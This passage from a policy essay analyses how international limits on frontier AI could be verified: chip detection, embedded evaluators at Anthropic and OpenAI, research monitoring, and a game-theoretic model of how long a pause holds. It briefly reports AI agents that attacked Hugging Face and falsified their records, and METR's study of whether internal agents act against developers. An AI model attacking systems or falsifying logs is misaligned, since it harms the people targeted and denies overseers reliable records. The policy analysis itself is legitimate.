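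Hidden chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten found that satellites can reliably identify data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s has large cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. In one study, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

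Electricity records have similar limits. Probably between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, but between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could investigate every site in the first group but would struggle with the second, especially since many factories and cold stores also draw power steadily day and night.

A cheat could make the 10^25 run even harder to detect by spreading it over a year, which would cut the requirement to about 800 chips and 1.1 megawatts. This would barely help in a declared data centre, because inspectors would have more months to sample the chips, but it would help a hidden site avoid detection by satellite. If a million chips were unaccounted for, the site would need less than a thousandth of them.

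The limit also determines which of the other methods work. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which includes the 10^25 run but not the 10^24 one. The larger run would take up about 3% of a 100,000-chip data centre's capacity for 90 days, which power sensors might detect, while the smaller one would take up 0.3%.

Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10^24 FLOP in their draft treaty, so they do not rely on satellites. They want intelligence agencies and police to find existing chips by combining sales records, informants, electricity data and surprise inspections. Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP would be much easier to verify, but developers could legally train much more capable models.

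All these figures concern training. A company needs far fewer chips to run a model that does AI research than to train one, so *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that inspectors could be confident about that use only by monitoring nearly every relevant cluster.

### Evaluators inside companies

Another approach is to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as employees, including company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto their reports. It can demand redactions, but METR may disclose that material was redacted and whether its absence affected the conclusions.

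Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Independent evaluators can examine that information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

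OpenAI announced a similar arrangement with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can take back all the authority METR has over it. METR also has ties to AI companies of a kind that might require an accountant to give up an audit: it acknowledges that some of its staff have close friends at the companies, and it works in a building that hosts some of their employees.

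Gyges is right about authority, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. But METR's evaluators have published estimates that went further than Anthropic's public statements, which suggests they are at least a partial check. A law could keep their access and remove the company's power to end it.

METR's reports also show that secrecy becomes a bigger problem as the questions become more sensitive. In early 2026 METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. The companies gave METR access to their best internal models, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from a few exceptions it identifies, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR's later study of Anthropic's research speed was much more heavily redacted, because Anthropic did not want to help other developers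 go faster. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

None of this lets one state verify what another is doing. The evaluators work for American companies by invitation, and China has no reason to treat their word as proof. They can examine only what happens at those companies, so they would not find a secret government project or a data centre that belongs to someone else. If Anthropic withholds evidence even from readers in its own country, it is unlikely to show more to Chinese inspectors. The arrangement is still useful practice, because governments can learn what access evaluators need before they try to negotiate that access with a rival.

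### Nuclear inspection and the problem of secrets

Supporters of AI verification often cite nuclear inspection as evidence that it can work. Shavit points out that the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, yet since 1970 the IAEA has helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia also let American inspectors make surprise visits to its missile sites under the START treaties, in return for the same right in the United States.

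The IAEA uses cameras that reveal if someone has tampered with them, and it checks the designs of new buildings for hidden rooms. AI inspectors could copy both methods. They would probably also need help from national intelligence agencies, which have often alerted the IAEA to violations.

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and test how enriched it is, but a chip looks the same whether it was used to train a forbidden model or run a permitted one. Katzke and Futerman argue that verification has worked best when the forbidden activity was easy to distinguish from civilian ones and had little to do with the rest of the economy. Frontier AI now meets neither condition very well.

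Inspectors with enough access to trust a company's records might also have enough to copy its best model. This is a serious objection to letting inspectors read code and training data, but a much weaker one to methods that reveal little information.

Baker and colleagues suggest recomputing training records in a secure building that both countries control. The inspecting country would supply and guard the computers so that it could trust the results. The inspected country would guard the building and check everything that left, to protect its secrets. The computers might output only "pass" or "fail". A thousand such answers would contain only 1,000 bits, while a model with a trillion eight-bit weights contains 8 trillion.

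Both sides would have to trust the equipment, though not each other's promises. Baker and colleagues recommend keeping the designs simple and public, and letting each country take apart a random sample of devices to look for hidden functions. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested part of the idea in a small pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, using security features in existing chips to evaluate a model confidentially. Those features might stop an ordinary thief but probably wouldn't stop a determined government.

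The objection is therefore strongest now, because the methods that best protect secrets are not ready. Governments that wanted an agreement immediately could still use a very crude method. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how a country could switch off or disconnect its chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that they have no power. The inspectors would learn almost nothing about the country's models, but the country would lose the use of those chips. To keep them running before better methods existed, it would have to let inspectors see much more.

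Undeclared sites are a separate problem, because cryptography doesn't help if inspectors don't know where the chips are. Inspectors would sometimes have to demand entry to a suspicious building, which might be a military base with nothing to do with AI. They would only need to confirm that it contained no large group of chips, but a government could easily refuse by saying it was protecting other secrets. Its rival would then have to decide whether the refusal was evidence of cheating.

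Governments can develop these methods before they agree on any limits. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes build the technical skills together. An early start would matter most for meters inside chips. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chipmakers would need between 18 months and four years to develop them, and that enough of the new chips would come into use after another four years. If the work began in January 2027, the meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

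## Can research be verified, and how long would limits hold?

Finke notes that even if inspectors could account for every chip, better algorithms and data would keep improving the models people could legally train. An agreement would therefore have to restrict research too, and somebody would have to check that researchers complied.

### Why research is harder to see than hardware

Research is harder to inspect than a data centre, which needs a large building and a power line. A better training method may be a few lines of code, and someone could think of it at home without using any equipment that an inspector could find.

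Researchers usually have to test their ideas on chips, but a small test looks like ordinary computing. For example, MIRI's draft treaty would allow clusters of up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites and require no approval for training runs of up to 10^22 operations. Sixteen H100s could complete at least twenty such runs a year. Each run would be within the training limit, so it could be illegal only because of its purpose.

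Bigger experiments are easier to find, and they matter a great deal. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

speed of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

If research speed is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour and C is the compute available for experiments, a secret laboratory with the usual staff but a tenth of the usual compute would work at about 35% of normal speed (0.1^0.45). If AI then gave it ten times as much labour, it would work about 26% faster than a normal laboratory (10^0.55 × 0.1^0.45 ≈ 1.26). The exponents are rough, and the second figure is too high because AI systems doing research also need chips to run on. But a shortage of chips slows a secret project less if AI can supply the labour, and a project that needs fewer people also has fewer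 potential witnesses.

### What inspectors could check

| Evidence | What it could reveal | How a cheat could avoid it | Cost to freedom and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | Work on banned topics, or experts who suddenly stop publishing | Publish something harmless | Censorship of open science |
| Staff records | Experts who have moved to an unexplained employer | Hire unknown people or use AI | Governments track researchers' jobs and travel |
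| Experimental compute | Tests that do not fit a company's declared work | Run many small tests, or mislabel them | Companies reveal unreleased products |
| Logs of AI agents | Each step of research that AI carried out | Run a downloaded model elsewhere | Inspectors see private code and conversations |
| Interviews | Hidden projects and false declarations | Coach or threaten staff | People feel pressure to inform on colleagues |

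A sudden stop in publication can be evidence of secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. This sign would be less useful for AI, because companies already keep much of their best research secret.

Banning publication is difficult in a free country. In 1979 the US government persuaded a judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, which the writer had based largely on public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. AI research would be harder to censor than bomb design, since far more people do it and most of them do it for ordinary commercial reasons.

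Inspectors checking experimental compute would need a definition of the work to look for. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose one for limits on how much compute companies use to improve AI. They exclude some safety and product work so that companies can use their remaining compute on safety and outsiders can still use the models, though counting everything an AI company does would be simpler. In doubtful cases they would rather count harmless work than miss something that speeds up AI, and they treat activities that need little compute as negligible. Ignoring those activities is sensible for slowing a large company over the next year, but small experiments could eventually matter a lot under a treaty meant to last for decades.

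AI makes research easier to verify in only one way. An AI agent usually leaves a log of what it tried and why, whereas an inspector cannot read a scientist's thoughts. Anthropic has proposed that developers publish measures of how well they oversee their agents and how they divide their compute, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures. Developers would have to store the logs where agents could not change them, since some agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified records. Logs cover only agents that run on a monitored system.

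Inspectors who see the research may still be unsure what it means. METR reported that much of the confidential evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it. Foreign inspectors would probably see less of the evidence and have less trust in what they saw.

### How MIRI would check research

Scher and colleagues propose that each country ban by law research that advances towards superintelligence and research that would make the treaty harder to verify. The main checks would include interviews, whistleblowers and each country's own intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues describe the restrictions as narrow, but might later widen them.

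Interviews would produce false alarms as well as discoveries. Suppose inspectors interview 50,000 researchers, of whom 50 work on a secret project. If the interviews expose half of the 50 and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else, inspectors will have 25 real cases and about 500 innocent suspects. Investigating them all would mean searching the messages and computers of many innocent people. Inspectors could reduce this harm by requiring a second piece of evidence before any search, but then they would catch fewer cheats.

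These methods might well find a project with hundreds of staff, but a small group using AI could escape detection. The ban could still slow research considerably even if it missed some groups, because most scientists obey the law and a ban would end the open conferences, grants and papers through which they build on one another's work. Scher and colleagues thought their agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it in 2025, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it.

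### How a compute limit wears down

Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If a capability needs 10^26 operations today, then after t years it needs

C = 10^26 / 6^(vt)

where v is the speed of algorithmic progress compared with their estimate. At v = 1, the requirement falls to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 4.6 × 10^23 after three. Using the same assumptions about H100s as in the earlier calculations, a 90-day training run would need 32,000 chips today but only about 150 in three years. Satellites would probably find the first site and would almost certainly miss the second.

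| Speed of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Operations needed after 1 year | After 3 years | Time until 10^24 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the estimate | 36 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^21 | 1.3 years |
| The estimate | 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.6 years |
| Half | 2.4 times | 4.1 × 10^25 | 6.8 × 10^24 | 5.1 years |
| A tenth | 1.2 times | 8.4 × 10^25 | 5.8 × 10^25 | 26 years |

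Restricting research would therefore make a compute limit last much longer, even if some people ignored the ban. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would stop people from reproducing a 10^26 FLOP model for less than three years if research continued normally, but for about 26 years if the ban slowed research by 90%. Without a ban, regulators could cut the limit to a sixth of its level every year, but that would soon affect universities and small businesses, and inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller clusters.

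Nobody knows the rate precisely. The image-recognition software mentioned earlier became 18 times as efficient in five years, or only about 1.8 times a year. AI that does more of the research could push the rate up. A limit might lower it, because many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones, a point Davidson (2026) discusses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In one invented example, a method makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. Developers under a limit would not get the full benefit of such methods, so figures from today's largest models may exaggerate how quickly the limit would lose its effect.

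The limits in current laws may already be too high. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates had usually been too high and that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

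According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, and it expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because it thinks its training is more efficient. McCandlish also wants rules to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

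One alternative is to limit a model's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text before any further training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that companies agree on a series of such limits and cross each one only when they are good enough at understanding and monitoring AI. A better algorithm lowers the loss just as more compute does, so algorithmic progress would not weaken this limit as it would a limit on compute. But as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that contributed to the behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

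### How far behind are the followers?

Open-weight models, whose weights can be downloaded, give a rough idea of how quickly others catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the date of each model's score on a broad index of tests with the date a closed model first reached that score. On December 3, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

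Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated in September that open models were about 4.4 months behind, based on the length of tasks they could complete, and cited an Epoch AI estimate of four months. These figures could understate the gap, because companies may have had better unreleased models for months.

Nobody can recall published weights, so a country planning to cheat could already have a model only a few months behind the public frontier when limits took effect. It could use that model for research on its own computers without leaving logs at any AI company. This lag does not show how long a leader could safely stop, however, because followers advance partly by copying the leader.

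### A model of an agreement with a clock

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) works out how long two rival countries could sustain a pause. In the main example, one country leads the other by six months, and both stop making AI more capable but continue safety research. Either could secretly resume, so the agreement works only if the other has time to discover this and restart its own programme before it loses too much ground.

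The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and by learning from the leader, which closes a fraction δ of the capability gap G each month. If the leader stops, the follower catches up in

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months. Suppose the follower gets 80% of its progress from the leader, so δG/a is about 3.9, and closes 13.2% of the gap each month. T is then ln(4.9) / 0.132, or about 12 months, even though the follower is only six months behind. It slows down as it catches up because there is less left to copy. This is the first of Gan's five propositions.

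The second concerns a leader that slows down alone. It keeps its lead indefinitely only if it advances at least as fast as the follower's own research does. In Gan's full simulation, where research speeds up over time, the leader could do this with only 0.86% of its compute, but it would eventually have almost no time to respond to a surprise.

Some domestic rules raise the risk of catastrophe if the follower keeps racing. When Gan ignores the follower, a rule like Amodei's waiting period, which makes researchers use an older model, cuts the chance that the leader's AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 68%. With the follower included, the rule raises the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 87%. The rule slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous and the follower can catch up.

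#### Why the time runs out

During a pause, the gap in capability stays the same but both countries keep adding computers. Gan assumes compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more computers and takes less time to catch up.

To find out when this would break the agreement, Gan gives each country four possible payoffs:

- 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond in time
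- 2.5 if both comply
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it waits while the other gets ahead

Let m be the rate at which inspectors would discover a secret programme, in findings per month, and w the number of months available to respond. They discover it in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw), after which both countries race. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw))

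which means that mw must be at least 0.383. Each country pays 27m for monitoring and gains 1.5 from cooperation, so m cannot exceed 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056. The agreement therefore needs a response time of at least 0.383 / 0.056, or 6.9 months using unrounded figures.

| Months into the pause | Time to respond | Findings per month needed | Payoff after monitoring costs | Better than racing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
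| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for enough inspections. The threat to restart is believable here under Gan's third proposition because the payoff from racing (1.0) exceeds the payoff from waiting (0.6). Under the fourth, a general rule, cooperation is possible only if the monitoring needed costs no more than either country gains by cooperating. Even when that condition is met, both countries might race because each expects the other to.

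Deterrence sets quite a low standard for inspection. Gan gives inspectors only a 32% chance, at the start, of discovering a secret programme in time, so a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A government that feared losing everything would not find those odds very reassuring. Holding the cheater's success rate to 10% would require 0.19 findings per month and cost 5.2, more than three times what either government gains from the agreement.

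#### How much the date depends on the inputs

| Change to the example | When cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | Until month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Until month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | Until month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Until month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never |
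| Both have equal AI and compute, and a 12-month lead is decisive | Until month 12.4 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, not half | Until month 10.8 |
| Perceived risks match Gan's scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed | Months 6.1 to 10.4 |
| The same, with a 25% chance | Until month 0.1 |

Closely matched rivals have less time to respond. A follower six months behind but with the leader's compute would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A smaller lead also shortens the time. If China were three months behind, as Raschka's figure for Kimi suggests, and still got 80% of its progress by learning from the leader, it would catch up in about six months by Gan's simple formula, which is too short for the agreement to start on the terms of the main example.

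In the 75% case, the greater danger makes the agreement harder to begin. Racing is so dangerous that a country that discovers cheating would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to resume racing isn't credible. After about six months of safety research, the danger falls enough to make the threat credible.

### Would Plan A pass?

Gan's result can be used to test Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a five-year pause from 2035 to 2040. With Gan's inputs, the agreement would break down less than a third of the way through. Gan also tried a 72-month pause in a world where AI advances half as fast. Cooperation lasted until month 19.1, or month 27.8 if both countries did the same amount of safety research. Both are well short of Plan A's 60 months.

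Gan does not conclude that Plan A would fail, and the comparison is imperfect. In Gan's example, AI is frozen when it can automate machine-learning engineering, whereas Plan A pauses it at about the level of top human experts. Plan A would also confine training to audited clusters and make research transparent, which should make cheating easier to find. But transparency would make the two countries more alike, which in Gan's model leaves them less time to respond.

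Anthropic's disclosure about compute also raises doubts about inspection. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Plan A's case that sharing new algorithms is safe rests on inspectors watching every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need fewer than 10^26 operations, hidden clusters may soon be large enough. About 7,900 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in a year while drawing 11 megawatts, close to the power draw of the smallest site that satellites reliably identify. After another year of sixfold progress, about 1,300 chips would be enough.

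In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers "most" of its models, so the strongest may have used more computation. Nesov guesses that matching Fable 5 would take about 10^26 operations even with the best new methods. That would leave inspectors some time, but less than five years if algorithms kept improving at the current rate.

### Which assumptions carry the result?

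The conclusion that time runs out depends mainly on compute continuing to grow. If both countries stopped adding chips, a secret programme started in the third year would be no faster than one started on the first day. Gan treats growth in compute as fixed and does not consider whether governments would build fewer data centres during a pause.

The model also leaves out improvements in algorithms during the pause. If algorithms improved sixfold each year on top of the hardware growth Gan assumes, effective compute would double about every 2.6 months. In the closest case Gan tested, where compute doubled every three months, cooperation ended at month 10.9. An agreement that restricts chips but lets research continue might therefore end considerably sooner than in the main example.

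Another important assumption is that a country loses its position as soon as its rival catches up with its frozen AI. But in Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out the 36 months and then restarts still finishes first, at month 39.6, because the follower does little research of its own. If only finishing first mattered, cheating would not give the follower a decisive advantage, but a temporary lead could be decisive if a country used it immediately, for example to disable its rival's weapons.

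The benefits of the pause depend on a further assumption that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other. Under that assumption, Gan finds that a 24-month mutual pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If the follower's AI remains dangerous after the leader finishes, the chance of catastrophe with the pause is 79%.

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration and says that some of them are not based on evidence. The game has no false alarms, and its monitoring costs leave out the risk of leaking secrets, which is probably one of the main reasons a government would refuse inspections. Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast. The game is more useful for showing that the ability to cheat can grow unnoticed while the gap in capability stays the same.

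### How to lengthen the time available

Limiting the growth of compute would address the problem most directly. Two countries could freeze their stocks of AI chips, or allow new chips only as replacements for old ones. The countries would give up some of the benefits of existing AI, since the same chips are used to run it for ordinary customers.

The leader could also protect its algorithms better. In Gan's simulation (an application of Proposition 5), halving how much the follower learns from the leader raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. But measures aimed only at the follower could make it less willing to sign an agreement, and stronger secrecy would make the leader's research harder to inspect.

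Preparation would help both sides. Cheaper inspection methods would let them afford more monitoring as the response time shrank. A country could also keep staff, data centres and a plan ready for a restart, because each month of delay in responding shortens cooperation by about four months.

The two countries could also agree to do the same safety research and let inspectors check it. If this reduced the chance of catastrophe under the agreement by about a third, as Gan's simulation suggests, both countries would gain more from complying and the agreement could last until month 25.5. The arrangement would be worthwhile as long as the extra inspections raised monitoring costs by less than about 27%.

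Finally, the treaty could set deadlines for detecting and responding to violations, and shorten them over time. Detecting cheating within a year would be barely enough on the first day and too slow a year later, when the follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up. By month 18, inspectors and governments would need to be able to discover a violation and respond within about seven months, and by month 24, within less than six. If they could not meet the next deadline, the two countries could schedule a joint restart before it took effect, which would give each less reason to restart secretly.
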